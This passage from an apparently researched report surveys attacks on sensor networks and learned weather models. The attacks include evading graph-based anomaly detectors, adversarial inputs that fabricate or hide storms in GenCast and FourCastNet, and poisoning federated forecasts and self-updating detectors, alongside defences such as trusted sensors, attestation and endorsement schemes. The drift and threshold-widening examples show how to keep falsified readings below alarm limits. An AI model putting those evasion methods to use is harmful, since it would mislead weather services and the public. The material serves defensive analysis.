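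A graph neural network treats sensors as points joined by links and passes information along them. Graph Deviation Network (GDN), a well-known detector of this kind, learns a list of numbers that describes each sensor's behaviour, then links the sensor to those with the most similar lists. It predicts each sensor's next reading from recent readings at the linked sensors, giving more weight to the more useful ones. The anomaly score is

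score = (|x − x̂| − median error) / interquartile range of the errors

and a score above a limit raises an alarm. GDN is in effect a neighbour check that learns who the neighbours are. In a weather network it would probably link stations in the same district, so colluding stations could support each other just as they do in simpler checks.

Xaviar and Ardakanian (2025), in *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks*, tested the anomaly detector GDN and a newer version, TopoGDN, against an attacker who knows which sensors the detector links. The attacker can't alter the target sensor's readings, but can alter those of five others to hide a real anomaly at the target or create a false one. The attacker also sees the other sensors' readings before sending false ones, and practises on a copy of the detector built from the original's past outputs.

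The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found. A perfect detector scores 1. The random changes replaced the readings of five randomly chosen sensors with arbitrary values from their normal range.

| Detector and data | No attack | Random changes | Planned changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN, air quality in Fresno | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
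| GDN, water treatment | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| GDN, water distribution | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| TopoGDN, air quality in Fresno | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| TopoGDN, water treatment | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| TopoGDN, water distribution | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

GDN did badly on the Fresno data even when the changes were random, so most of its drop there had little to do with the attacker's knowledge. TopoGDN did much better with random changes, but its score fell by 0.29 to 0.44 points under the planned attack. Protecting only the most important sensor is evidently not enough if the detector checks it against unprotected ones.

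Xaviar and Ardakanian allowed planned changes as large as a tenth of each sensor's range, which for a thermometer with a range of 40 °C would be 4 °C. They also set very lenient alarm limits, using the highest score on normal data. For GDN, this was between 22 and 27 interquartile ranges above the typical error. A stricter limit might have caught more of the hidden anomalies, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

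### What the benchmarks measure

Published scores for learned detectors are often much too optimistic. One reason is point adjustment, a scoring rule that counts a whole anomaly as detected if the detector flags a single time step of it (*PaAno*, 2026). A detector that flags 1% of time steps at random has a 63% chance of hitting an anomaly that lasts 100 steps, and then gets credit for all 100. For an anomaly that lasts 500 steps, the chance is over 99%. Some studies have found almost perfect scores for random detectors, according to *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025).

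*Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) describes evidence that, under stricter scoring, PCA and other simple baselines often outperform complex neural networks, which sometimes miss even simple anomalies.

The benchmarks also contain few anomalies of the kind that coordinated readings would produce. Pinet and colleagues searched eight standard datasets, including the two water datasets in the table, for anomalies that changed the correlation between sensors while each sensor stayed within three standard deviations of its recent average. They found none among the 373 anomalies long enough to test.

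That result alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because an anomaly with 50 time steps and 38 sensors contains 1,900 readings, and normally distributed noise would push about five of them past three standard deviations. But on six of the eight datasets, at least half of the anomalies had some sensor past that limit in 89% or more of their time steps, far more than noise would explain. Even with much looser limits for single sensors, at most 34 of the 373 anomalies were visible only in the correlations.

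Pinet and colleagues then made artificial data in which only the relationships between sensors were wrong. Detectors that judged each sensor separately did no better than chance, while those that used the relationships found the anomalies. A simple linear autoencoder beat two of the latest neural networks. A high score on the standard datasets is therefore poor evidence that a detector can find false readings that look normal individually.

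Performance in simulation doesn't reliably carry over to real equipment. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and a real facility that circulates liquid sodium. The disturbances followed a model of what an attacker might do, and each detector had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. On the simulator, the classical statistical methods caught every instance of six of the seven disturbances. On the real plant, detection rates fell unevenly, and the neural networks did worst.

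Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which is strict by the standards of this research, would produce seven false alarms a day in the 50-station network.

### Tests against an informed attacker

Even a fair benchmark usually contains a fixed set of anomalies, whereas an attacker can study the detector and adjust. Illiano criticised earlier sensor-network research for considering only simplistic attacks. *Coordinated Data-Falsification Attacks in Consensus-based Distributed Kalman Filtering* (2019) tests a planned attack. The attacker tries to cause the largest error without alerting the honest sensors, and chooses both the sensors to control and the pattern of false data accordingly. In simulations, this attack worked better than naive or uncoordinated ones.

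Erba and Taormina (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, compared two attackers. One could query the detector and search for readings it accepted. The other knew nothing about the detector but trained an autoencoder to make abnormal readings look normal. The second attack worked against three types of neural network, so keeping the detector's design secret gave little protection. *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) also considers attackers who know neither the physics of the plant nor the alarm limits.

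The number of sensors an attacker must control depends on the method. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) notes that replaying old readings worked poorly in Erba's tests unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the measurements. Replayed data conflict with readings from the uncompromised sensors. But in another study it cites, attackers who tailored their false readings hid real attacks on a water-treatment system by altering an average of 2.87 of 12 sensors.

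Many recent detectors have not been tested this way. *IstGPT* (2026) describes a detector that uses a large language model and a graph of how an industrial plant's parts depend on each other. The paper concedes that an attacker who knew the graph might make false readings look normal, but argues that satisfying all the constraints at once gets harder as the system grows. That is plausible when the attacker replays old readings or forges them carelessly, but the results for GDN and TopoGDN suggest more caution, because changes to five sensors were enough in networks of 41 to 127.

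*Graph Machine Learning* (2026), a review of graph-based methods for power grids, describes detectors that do very well on standard test grids with up to 300 buses. It concludes that future detectors must face attackers who adapt to them. *Resilient Consensus-Based Target Tracking under False Data Injection Attacks in Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) partly addresses this by including false data close to the alarm limit. With half the network's members compromised, the detector missed some of these smaller attacks, but the position estimates were still much more accurate than without it. A test that an attacker can partly evade may therefore be well worth running.

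In their 2018 work on event integrity, Illiano and colleagues made the informed attacker part of the design process. Their program searches for the false readings that do the most damage while staying undetected, and estimates how many compromised sensors a network can tolerate. It also shows which readings an attacker would have to invent, and can work out where to place sensors to reach a chosen level of resilience. They tested it on a wildfire-monitoring network. The search may miss the best attack, so the real tolerance could be lower than the estimate.

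## What shifted inputs do to a model's predictions

False readings that pass the checks can change a model's predictions much more than they would change an average, although this usually takes small changes to a great many inputs. The false readings also stay in the archive, where they can cause errors in models and detectors later trained on it.

### Why small changes can add up

If no reading changes by more than 0.01 °C, a weighted average of the readings can't either, because its weights are positive and add up to 1. A learned model's prediction can change by more, because some of its weights can be negative. Forecasts often depend on differences, such as how much warmer the coast is than the hills.

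If a model is a weighted sum of *n* inputs and each input changes by at most ε, the output can move by up to

maximum shift = ε · (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_n|)

Suppose a model uses 10,000 grid values, of which 5,010 have a weight of +0.05 and 4,990 a weight of −0.05. Warming every value by 1 °C raises the forecast by 1 °C, just as it would raise an average. But if an attacker raises the values with positive weights by 0.01 °C and lowers the others by the same amount, the forecast rises by 5 °C. Random errors of that size mostly cancel and typically move the forecast by only 0.05 °C.

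An attacker who controls only a few sensors can shift the forecast much less. Adding 3 °C to four inputs with positive weights raises this forecast by 0.6 °C. Raising it by 5 °C would require adding 25 °C to all four, which almost any check would catch.

Real forecasting models are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they respond to small changes in roughly the same way, with weights that depend on the day's weather. Someone with a copy of the model can calculate these weights and search for a small change that pushes the forecast towards a chosen result. Many weather models also use each forecast as the input for the next, so an early error can grow.

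Tests with random noise are poor evidence of how a model would cope with an attack. Even random noise affects some models far more than others. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) added it to the inputs of six models. The errors of Microsoft's Aurora settled at a constant level, while those of Google DeepMind's GraphCast at first grew exponentially. Aurora tended to remove the noise as it ran, but it might not remove a pattern that an attacker had designed to persist.

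### Fabricated storms in GenCast

In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, a Google model that predicts global weather in 12-hour steps. At each step, GenCast starts from random noise and refines it into a forecast, guided by the two latest states of the atmosphere. The randomness makes the model harder to attack, because a change to the inputs that works in one run may fail in the next.

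Imgrund and colleagues picked 100 places at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, and a random time in 2022 for each. They looked for small changes to the weather data that would make GenCast predict extreme wind, heat or rain there two days later. They required the changes to each variable to average zero over the globe, and capped the added noise at 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error. This error is the difference between a short-range forecast and the state that data assimilation produces by combining that forecast with new observations.

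| Forecast | Added noise needed for an extreme forecast | Average increase at the 0.25% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | About 0.08% | 30.7 m/s |
| Temperature | About 0.08% | 24.6 °C |
| Rain in 12 hours | Under 0.05% | 221 mm |

The wind increase, averaged over 12 hours, is about as strong as the peak winds of a Category 1 hurricane. Places far from the equator needed somewhat more noise, but still less than the cap.

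The same method could conceal real events. Imgrund and colleagues altered the data from two and a half days before the peak of three historical disasters. The rain that Cyclone Amphan brought in 2020 disappeared from the forecast for the target region, and the predicted storm appeared to weaken naturally over the sea. Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall moved away from New Orleans. The attack on the 2006 European heat wave lowered the predicted temperatures too far. GenCast predicted an implausible 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which a forecaster would probably have questioned.

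It is unclear how much of this sensitivity comes from GenCast and how much from the atmosphere, which is chaotic. Small differences in the starting state can also produce large differences in a physics-based forecast. Imgrund and colleagues tested only GenCast. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) distinguishes changes that exploit flaws in a model from physically plausible changes to the atmosphere. Running the altered data through a physics-based model would help to separate GenCast's sensitivity from the atmosphere's.

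### An idealised test for the added noise

Imgrund and colleagues also tested whether a defender could notice the attack. They gave the defender an unrealistic advantage by assuming that the natural noise is normally distributed, with a constant variance that the defender knows exactly. Under this assumption, the attack makes the variance slightly too large, which a chi-square test can detect. For each target, they used the smallest change that produced an extreme forecast. The test caught 3.07% of the attacks on wind forecasts, 2.96% on temperature and 0.20% on rain.

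They concluded that statistical detection is not a viable defence, but the figures don't fully support this. Added noise can only make such a test more likely to raise an alarm, so its false-alarm rate can't have been above 0.2%. GenCast takes in a new state every 12 hours, so allowing a false-alarm rate of 1% would raise only about seven false alarms a year and catch more attacks.

The low detection rates also apply to the weakest successful attacks, not to those at the cap. A variance estimated from *n* independent values has a relative standard error of √(2/n), or about 0.06% for the 5 million values in one of GenCast's input states. If an attack raises the standard deviation of the noise by 0.08%, the variance rises by 0.16%, or 2.5 standard errors, which a strict test will often miss. Raising the standard deviation by 0.25% would increase the variance by about eight standard errors,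 which the test would almost always catch. An older attack method needed more noise to fake extreme heat, though still less than the cap, and the test caught 46% of its attacks.

This calculation overstates how well a defender would do in practice. Weather errors at neighbouring points are correlated, so 5 million values contain much less independent information, and nobody knows the natural variance to within a fraction of a percent. But the test uses only the variance. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that their attack does not strictly respect the physical relationships between variables, so checking those relationships might work better. Natural measurement errors also break them, so this check would cause some false alarms.

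### From the grid back to the sensors

In the GenCast attack, Imgrund and colleagues changed the assimilated grid rather than the sensor readings. The grid has 65,160 points, and they could change it anywhere on the globe. The paper's abstract says the attack alters less than 0.1% of the measurements. In the experiments, though, the percentages refer to the size of the added noise, and nothing limited how many values the attack could change.

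They chose the cap to represent a single polar-orbiting satellite. About 100 satellites contribute to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' data assimilation, so they estimated that an average one accounts for about 1% of the observation error, and set the cap below that. They allowed global changes because such a satellite passes over every point on Earth about twice a day. No group of ground stations has that coverage, and satellites supply about 90% of the assimilated data.

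Imgrund and colleagues reply that the attack is still realistic because it adds only noise, the cap is conservative, and the simulated defender is stronger than any real one. This is a reasonable defence of the amount of noise, but it doesn't show that an attacker could create the required pattern. Data assimilation spreads each reading over the surrounding area in a smooth shape that the attacker doesn't choose. An attacker with four thermometers can set only four numbers at a time, and would have to use them to approximate a detailed pattern of millions of values.

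The attacker also needs the model's weights, which is realistic today because the developers of many leading weather models have published them. If the weights were secret, the attacker would have to learn from the published forecasts. Imgrund and colleagues calculate that 1,000 trials, a low number for attacks of this kind, would take 500 days at one forecast every 12 hours. The attacker could instead train a copy of the model on its published forecasts, but collecting enough of them would also take a long time.

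Timing also makes the attack harder, because the attacker has to prepare the changes before the true state of the atmosphere is known and must rely on a forecast of it. Weather services also issue new forecasts from new data, so one false input affects only some of them. To keep a fake storm in the forecast for two days, the attacker would have to keep falsifying data. Imgrund and colleagues point out that this could also help the attacker, because data assimilation carries earlier errors forward and the changes could be spread over a longer period.

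Some of these obstacles may disappear, because researchers are developing models that read raw observations directly and so combine data assimilation and forecasting in one system. An attacker with a copy of such a model could calculate how the forecast responds to each reading. A defender could use the same calculation to find the most influential stations and protect them first.

Imgrund and colleagues recommend delaying large-scale use of AI weather models unless their data sources can be fully trusted. Their experiment is good evidence that GenCast is fragile, but weaker evidence that anyone could exploit this through a few sensors.

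### Changes confined to one variable or region

In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closer to a local attack. They studied NVIDIA's weather model FourCastNet, and its developers had already found that adding random noise to the inputs barely changed its average forecast. Arif and colleagues instead searched for input changes that would make the 24-hour forecast resemble the weather expected after 120 hours. This worked when they could alter all 20 of the model's variables, and almost as well when they could alter only the temperature near the ground.

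Arif and colleagues then let the attacker change any temperature value, but only within a rectangle covering much of South America, about 6% of the grid. The forecast for that region changed but did not match the attacker's target. They suspect that the model dilutes local changes by mixing information from different places.

The reported size of the South American changes is about a tenth that of the random noise. This is misleading, because the measure adds up changes over the whole grid and all 20 variables. The noise affected every value, while the attack changed only about one in 350, typically by about twice as much as the noise did.

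That may be a large change in degrees. *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) gives a standard deviation of 21 °C for global temperatures in a coarser version of the same data. If Arif and colleagues measured their noise in units of this standard deviation, as seems likely, the attack typically changed the South American temperatures by about 12 °C. They added a penalty for sharp edges, which made the changes look smoother on a map, but a comparison with an ordinary forecast would expose errors that large.

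Deng and colleagues tried to change the forecast for one place while leaving the rest of the map alone. For temperature, they aimed for a change of 9 to 10 °C. They attacked an adapted version of FourCastNet and a smaller model called CLCRN, and knew the weights of both. Their method mostly changes fine local detail in the inputs, which preserves the broad weather patterns. On global temperature data, it changed the inputs by an average of only about 0.2 °C. It affected the rest of the map less than most of the other methods did, but the forecast for the chosen place was often further from the target.

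For comparison, they adapted an attack on traffic forecasts that alters only the most influential locations. This is one of the few measurements of how much less effective an attack becomes when the attacker can't alter every sensor. Leaving out a quarter of the locations hardly mattered in CLCRN. For global temperatures in FourCastNet, the error at the target was almost nine times as large as when the attacker could alter every location. But the attack still altered 990 of 1,320 locations in one dataset and 1,536 of 2,048 in the other, whereas four stations would be about 0.3% of the locations in the smaller dataset.

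Deng and colleagues also tried to detect the altered inputs with three standard methods. PCA caught 7% of the inputs made by their own attack. The local outlier factor, which compares how isolated each input is with how isolated its neighbours are, caught 53%. An isolation forest, which flags inputs that are easy to separate from the rest, caught 95%, but it raised about one false alarm for every two attacks it caught. Attacks would be far rarer in real use than in this test, so nearly all of its alarms would be false.

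An attacker may care less about the weather map than about a decision based on it. Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, tried to move the predicted tracks of tropical cyclones. Their system passes GraphCast's forecast to a program that finds cyclones from features such as low pressure and strong wind. The main attack alters the forecast after GraphCast has produced it, which false sensor readings can't do directly. The researchers then used the altered forecasts to search for false inputs to GraphCast that would lead to the same track.

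Studies of other kinds of forecast often make similar assumptions about the attacker's access. According to Imgrund and colleagues, earlier studies of attacks on forecasts for renewable energy planning assumed that the attacker could alter the weather forecasts themselves or past power generation records. Deng, Galib and colleagues note that the energy studies mostly ignored how weather varies from place to place, and that attacks on traffic forecasts mostly try to disrupt predictions across the whole network. Researchers have given much less attention to attackers limited to a few neighbouring sensors.

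### Learning from a false record

The harm from training-data poisoning depends on the relationship that the false readings suggest to the model.

A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average outcome under given conditions. Suppose the district's four compromised stations raise its average by 1.71 °C on 30 evenings in a year. If those evenings are chosen at random, a model retrained on that year will predict evening temperatures about 0.14 °C too high, which hardly matters. If they are all the calm, clear evenings of the year, a model that uses wind and cloud as inputs can learn the full 1.71 °C error for such evenings, though its average accuracy over the year would look almost unchanged.

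A constant bias can be less harmful than an occasional one. Suppose the district usually cools by 6 °C between afternoon and evening, and the model learns to forecast the evening temperature by subtracting this drop from the afternoon reading. If the stations read 3 °C too high all day, the difference is still 6 °C and the model learns the right rule. But if the attacker adds 3 °C to only the evening readings, the district seems to cool by 3 °C, and the model's evening forecasts will be 3 °C too warm even after the stations are repaired.

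Chichifoi, Merizzi and Colajanni (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Federated Learning for Temperature Forecasting*, tested the effects of poisoned training data using European temperature maps from 2015 to 2020. They divided the area into nine regions. Each region trained a model on its own data, and a central server repeatedly averaged the nine models into one. In one attack, the poisoned regions subtracted 2 °C from every temperature the model was learning to predict. In the other, they set about a tenth of each map to 45 °C, the highest temperature on the scale.

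Chichifoi and colleagues also tried replacing the server's plain average with a trimmed mean. The table gives the mean squared error when the poisoning began at the start of training.

| Attack | Poisoned regions | Plain average | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| All temperatures lowered | 1 | 7.7 | 4.7 |
| All temperatures lowered | 3 | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| All temperatures lowered | 5 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
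| Hot patch | 1 | 4.3 | 15.8 |
| Hot patch | 3 | 4.7 | 33.4 |
| Hot patch | 5 | 22.2 | 22.4 |

With plain averaging, a single poisoned region made the forecasts 1.9 °C too cold on average. The hot patch did little damage until five of the nine regions contained it. The trimmed mean stopped the first attack but made the hot patch much more damaging when only one or three regions were poisoned. Chichifoi and colleagues explain that regions with different climates naturally produce different models, so the trimmed mean kept the effects of the patch and discarded contributions from unpoisoned regions. Similarly, the neighbour check in the seven-station district rejected the uncompromised stations.

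Some of these results are hard to explain. One poisoned region produced nearly the full 2 °C error, even though data from the eight unpoisoned regions should have kept correcting the model. A trimmed mean almost eliminated the damage from five poisoned contributions out of nine, even though it cannot remove that many. The paper also lists identical error figures for two different attacks that began halfway through training, so at least one of those rows is probably a mistake. Someone should repeat the experiment before weather services rely on its numbers.

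Even taken at face value, that result is weak evidence about small clusters of sensors, because each poisoned region was a ninth of the map. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) found that similar training across many devices was highly robust to poisoning under practical conditions, as long as the server used robust averaging. But it considered attackers who want to make the model worse overall, and a bias in one district on calm evenings would be harder to notice.

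### Detectors that learn the drift

Detectors often learn from recent data too, because instruments age and their surroundings change. A detector that never updated would keep raising alarms after someone built a car park beside a weather station. But updating lets an attacker change what the detector classifies as normal.

Suppose a detector allows for the season and keeps a baseline *b* for each station, which it updates every day with

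b_new = b + 0.05·(x − b)

where x is the day's reading. It raises an alarm if the reading differs from the baseline by more than 2 °C. The true temperature stays at 20 °C, and the attacker makes the reading drift upward by 0.05 °C a day. Without noise, the result is as follows.

| Day | Reading | Difference from a fixed baseline of 20 °C | Moving baseline | Difference from the moving baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
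| 20 | 21.0 °C | 1.0 °C | 20.4 °C | 0.6 °C |
| 40 | 22.0 °C | 2.0 °C | 21.1 °C | 0.9 °C |
| 60 | 23.0 °C | 3.0 °C | 22.0 °C | 1.0 °C |
| 100 | 25.0 °C | 5.0 °C | 24.0 °C | 1.0 °C |

As in the earlier drift example, the fixed baseline triggers an alarm on day 41, but the moving baseline never does, because it follows the reading and the difference between them never exceeds 1 °C. In general, this difference levels off at the daily drift divided by the update rate, so this detector misses any drift of up to 0.1 °C a day, however long it lasts.

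If the attacker stops after day 60, the thermometer's first correct reading of 20 °C is 2.1 °C below the baseline and sets off the alarm. The operator might then send a repair crew to a station that has just started working properly. A sudden real rise to 24 °C on the same day would not set off the alarm, because it is only 1.9 °C above the baseline. Leaving flagged readings out of the updates wouldn't prevent this, since the detector flagged nothing during the drift.

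Lowering the update rate from 0.05 to 0.01 helps, because the same drift then sets off the alarm on day 51. But after a genuine change, the baseline takes about 69 days to adjust halfway, compared with about 14 days at the faster rate. Keeping a copy of last year's baseline would also reveal the drift, but it wouldn't show whether an attacker, an ageing instrument or the new car park had caused it.

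An attacker can also widen the alarm limit. Suppose the detector sets its limit at 3.7 times the standard deviation of past residuals, which gives the usual 2 °C for honest data. For a fifth of the hours in the record, the attacker reports values 1.5 °C too high or too low, in equal numbers. Nearly all of them pass and the average stays the same, but the limit rises to about 3.1 °C when it is next calculated. A false offset of 3 °C will then usually go undetected. A limit based on the median size of the residuals would rise only to about 2.6 °C.

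There is less experimental evidence on poisoned detectors than on poisoned forecasts. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) simulated a network whose nodes learn together to recognise anomalies. The attacker reversed some labels in the training data at certain nodes, so normal examples could be labelled as attacks and vice versa. The damage spread over several links to nodes whose own data were correct. Some poisoned nodes seemed to become more accurate, because they had performed poorly before the attack and the reversed labels made their mistakes look correct.

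## Evidence from outside the neighbourhood

An attacker's readings can't change a baseline fixed at 20 °C, so it catches a slow drift that a moving baseline misses. Defences against a cluster of compromised stations likewise need some evidence whose errors the attacker doesn't control. That evidence might come from a secured station, a test of the device's software, another kind of instrument or a person who visits the site.

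### Trusted sensors in a large network

López-Valcarce and Romero studied a network of 400 sensors used to detect something that spreads smoothly, such as a chemical spill. Their simulations represent any such spill with 20 numbers. The ordinary detector fits a smooth pattern to the readings, then compares the variation the pattern explains with the remaining variation, which it treats as noise.

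An attacker who controls at least 21 of the 400 sensors can hide a spill without erasing its pattern. The attacker can find false offsets that match no smooth pattern, so they leave the fit unchanged but increase the leftover variation until the spill looks like a faint trace in very noisy data.

The safest remedy is to use only the trusted sensors. Attacks on the others cannot affect it, but it needs more than 20 trusted sensors and discards all other data. With 30 trusted sensors out of 400, it worked poorly even without an attack, because those 30 pick up only about 7.5% of the spill's signal.

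A second detector fits the pattern to all 400 readings but estimates the noise without the part of the untrusted readings that fits no smooth pattern. An attacker can therefore no longer hide by manipulating that part. However, the noise estimate then depends on the few trusted sensors and is imprecise, so the detector misses more real spills.

A third option runs the ordinary test and a separate test for an attack, and raises an alarm if either is triggered. Weak attacks barely affect the ordinary test and strong ones trigger the attack test, but some medium-strength attacks evade both. When there was no attack, the second detector outperformed this combination only once about a third of the sensors were trusted.

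All of this concerns attackers who hide real events. An attacker who wants a false alarm can set off the attack test, although the operator would see which test had fired. López-Valcarce and Romero also generated the spill patterns at random instead of placing sensors on a map, so any trusted sensor in their simulation gave information about the whole field. A real sensor 50 km from a small spill may reveal nothing about it.

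### One trusted station in the district

In the seven-station district, suppose four stations falsely read 23 °C and one of the three honest stations is trusted. The aggregator flags any station that differs from the trusted one by more than 2 °C. Because this check doesn't depend on what most stations report, each false station fails it 92% of the time, whether four or all six of the untrusted stations are false.

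The check is noisier than a comparison with six neighbours because it relies on a single reading. It wrongly flags a station with genuine readings about once in 200 comparisons, versus once in 4,700 with six neighbours.

Smaller offsets still pass. If the attacker keeps the four stations just under 2 °C too warm, the district average rises by up to 1.14 °C, ignoring noise. The operator could prevent this by using the trusted station alone, but the standard error would rise from 0.19 to 0.5 °C. This is the same trade-off as in the 400-sensor network.

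Averaging readings over time makes steady offsets easier to detect. Over 24 hourly readings with independent noise, the average difference between two stations has a standard error of 0.14 °C, so a constant offset of 1 °C stands out clearly. However, the operator needs records from before the attack to know how much the two sites normally differ.

A single trusted station can't show whether a burst of warm air reached the other four stations but missed its own site. If natural differences between sites have a standard deviation of 1 °C, the 2 °C limit will flag about 10% of genuine readings. A trusted station can also break, so when it disagrees with all six others, the operator needs a second trusted station or a site visit to find out which is wrong.

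The number of trusted stations needed depends on what the network has to estimate. As with protected meters in a power grid, the trusted sensors must determine the whole state by themselves. One station is enough for a single district temperature. A valley where the temperature changes at a steady rate needs two, and a region where each district has its own weather needs at least one per district.

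Each of these is expensive to secure. López-Valcarce and Romero point out that protection has to cover the sensor's surroundings as well as the device, since an attacker can alter the air or water it measures. They suggest choosing the devices that already collect data for a cluster, or sensors with a high reputation. Choosing by reputation looks risky because of on-off attacks.

### Checking the software instead of the reading

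Software attestation checks whether a device's program has been altered, and it costs less than a fence. A trusted computer sends the device a random number, and the device must combine it with the contents of its own memory and return the result within a time limit. An altered program should give the wrong answer or take too long.

The time limit is hard to set in practice. Steiner measured how long messages took between two small computers in a busy university library, and found that the delays varied too much for one fixed limit to work well. A generous limit makes every device do more work, and an honest device may still miss it. Steiner's solution is to send several challenges with short limits and require only one correct answer in time.

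*A Distributed Hierarchy Framework for Enhancing Cyber Security of Control Center Applications* (2020) applies attestation to power-grid control centres. It uses software attestation because this needs no extra hardware, but acknowledges that attacks on it exist and that hardware attestation generally gives better guarantees. The computers test each other and then agree on which are malicious, so the design must assume that fewer than half are.

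A device can also pass the test and run altered software afterwards. Security researchers call this the gap between time of check and time of use, or TOCTOU. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (2025) is an attempt to deal with it.

Attestation also can't detect a warmed thermometer or, in Steiner's example, a match lit beside a sensor. Inspecting the readings may reveal the match, and attestation may reveal colluding sensors whose readings look normal, so it makes sense to use both.

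In *Unity is strength!*, Illiano, Steiner and Lupu (2017) proposed three combinations. Steiner's thesis details the simulations, in which 50, 100 or 150 of 200 battery-powered sensors falsely reported a wildfire. The battery figures below are for 50 compromised sensors.

| Method | When a sensor has to attest | Compromised sensors found | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection alone | Never | About half | 47 days |
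| Attestation alone | With every reading | Nearly all | 36 days |
| Detect and attest | When any anomaly appears in the network | About 99% | 43 days |
| Group subset attestation | When an anomaly appears, for a sample from each group of similar sensors | About 96% | 47 days |
| Cascade | When inspection blames that sensor | About half | 47 days |

The second combination offers the best trade-off. It groups sensors by how their readings vary together, then tests random members of each group until one result clearly dominates. This required testing about a quarter of the sensors. The last combination saves as much power but cannot find a sensor that inspection has missed.

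Detection was slow, though. With 50 or 100 compromised sensors, inspection took 28 rounds of readings, or almost two hours at about four minutes a round, to detect an anomaly and trigger attestation. Fire crews would probably have left long before then. The simulations also covered only attacks made by altering software.

A more basic problem is that all three combinations use attestation only after inspection flags something, so readings designed to pass the statistical tests would never trigger it. The operator can close this gap by also attesting a few sensors at random. Steiner argues that random attestation is reliable only if it covers about as many sensors as there are honest ones. That is roughly the number needed to be certain of finding a compromised sensor, but a good chance of finding one takes far fewer. If 50 of 200 sensors are compromised, attesting ten at random finds at least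 one of them 95% of the time. Small clusters are harder to catch this way. Attesting five of the 50 weather stations at random finds at least one of the district's four only 35% of the time.

### Instruments with different errors

When the readings fit an attack and a real event equally well, a different instrument can break the tie.

In the earlier example, real storms in the district outnumbered fabricated ones by 100 to 1. Suppose the gauges report a storm, and radar shows heavy rain in 90% of real storms and 5% of cases with no storm.

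| Other evidence | Chance that the storm is fabricated |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Radar shows the storm | 0.06% |
| Radar shows no storm | 9% |
| Radar and a second, equally good instrument show no storm | 47% |

If the radar also shows the storm, that is strong evidence that the storm is real. Radar errors are much more common than attacks, so a radar that disagrees with the sensors is only a reason to investigate further. Even when two instruments contradict the sensors, the odds of an attack are only about 50 percent.

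The last row also requires the two instruments to make independent errors. Radar and satellites don't quite meet this condition, because their operators calibrate both with rain gauges. Calibrating the radar with gauges outside the area it is checking would reduce the problem, but the calibration would be less accurate because radar errors vary from place to place.

Cost is the other limit. Satellites and radar networks are expensive and need specialised staff, according to Eos' *The AI Revolution in Weather Forecasting Is Here*. A service that already has them can cheaply check sensor readings against their data, but regions with few rain gauges often lack radar as well.

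Data from a different operator can help even if both operators use the same kind of instrument, because access to one company's stations doesn't give an attacker access to another's. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that the betting company Kalshi announced in August 2026 that it would use data from The Weather Company to verify the outcome of some weather bets. Kalshi's climate and weather bets were on course for $1.1 billion a year, so the incentive to tamper is considerable. Whether the change makes tampering harder depends on how many stations contribute to each verified temperature, since a new supplier that passes on the reading of the same airport thermometer wouldn't provide an independent check.

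### A second forecast

A weather service could also compare a learned model's forecast with a physics-based one. Imgrund and colleagues, who fabricated storms in GenCast's forecasts, object that forecasters who consult the physics-based model only when the learned model predicts something extreme will miss a concealed event, because the altered forecast shows ordinary weather. They add that two good forecasts often disagree without any tampering, so disagreement doesn't prove an attack.

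Running both models every time overcomes the first objection. Many weather services already have a physics-based forecast, so the main added burden is the time forecasters spend on disagreements between the models. The second objection is harder to overcome, for the same reason as with radar.

An attack through sensors can mislead both models because they usually start from the same estimate of the atmosphere. A faint pattern designed to exploit one model may have little effect on the other, but if false readings from four thermometers make the estimate for a district 1.7 °C too warm, both forecasts start with that error and can agree on the wrong answer.

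A weather service could run its forecast without one district's stations and compare the result with the usual forecast. A large difference would show that the forecast depends heavily on those stations, but not that their readings are wrong, since the first station to record a real storm also changes the forecast a lot. The operator would then know which readings to check more closely before anyone acts on them.

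### Requiring several endorsements

*An Interleaved Hop-by-Hop Authentication Scheme for Filtering of Injected False Data*, by Zhu, Setia and colleagues, describes a defence in which the base station accepts a report only if at least *t* + 1 sensors endorse it, each with a code computed from its own secret key. For instance, *t* + 1 neighbouring sensors might have to agree that the temperature is above 150 °F before the network reports a fire. An attacker who controls up to *t* sensors can't produce enough valid codes.

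The scheme also stops false reports on the way, which saves the batteries of devices that would otherwise relay them. Each relay checks a code from a device *t* + 1 steps further back and replaces it with a new one. If every device knows its correct partners, at most *t* honest relays pass on a false report before one of them rejects it.

The guarantee ends once the attacker controls *t* + 1 sensors, because a false report then carries as many valid endorsements as a real one. Raising *t* makes false alarms harder to cause but real events easier to conceal, since the attacker's sensors can refuse to endorse them. The numbers for the seven stations in the district are as follows.

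| Endorsements required | Compromised stations needed to fabricate an event | Compromised stations needed to conceal one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 |

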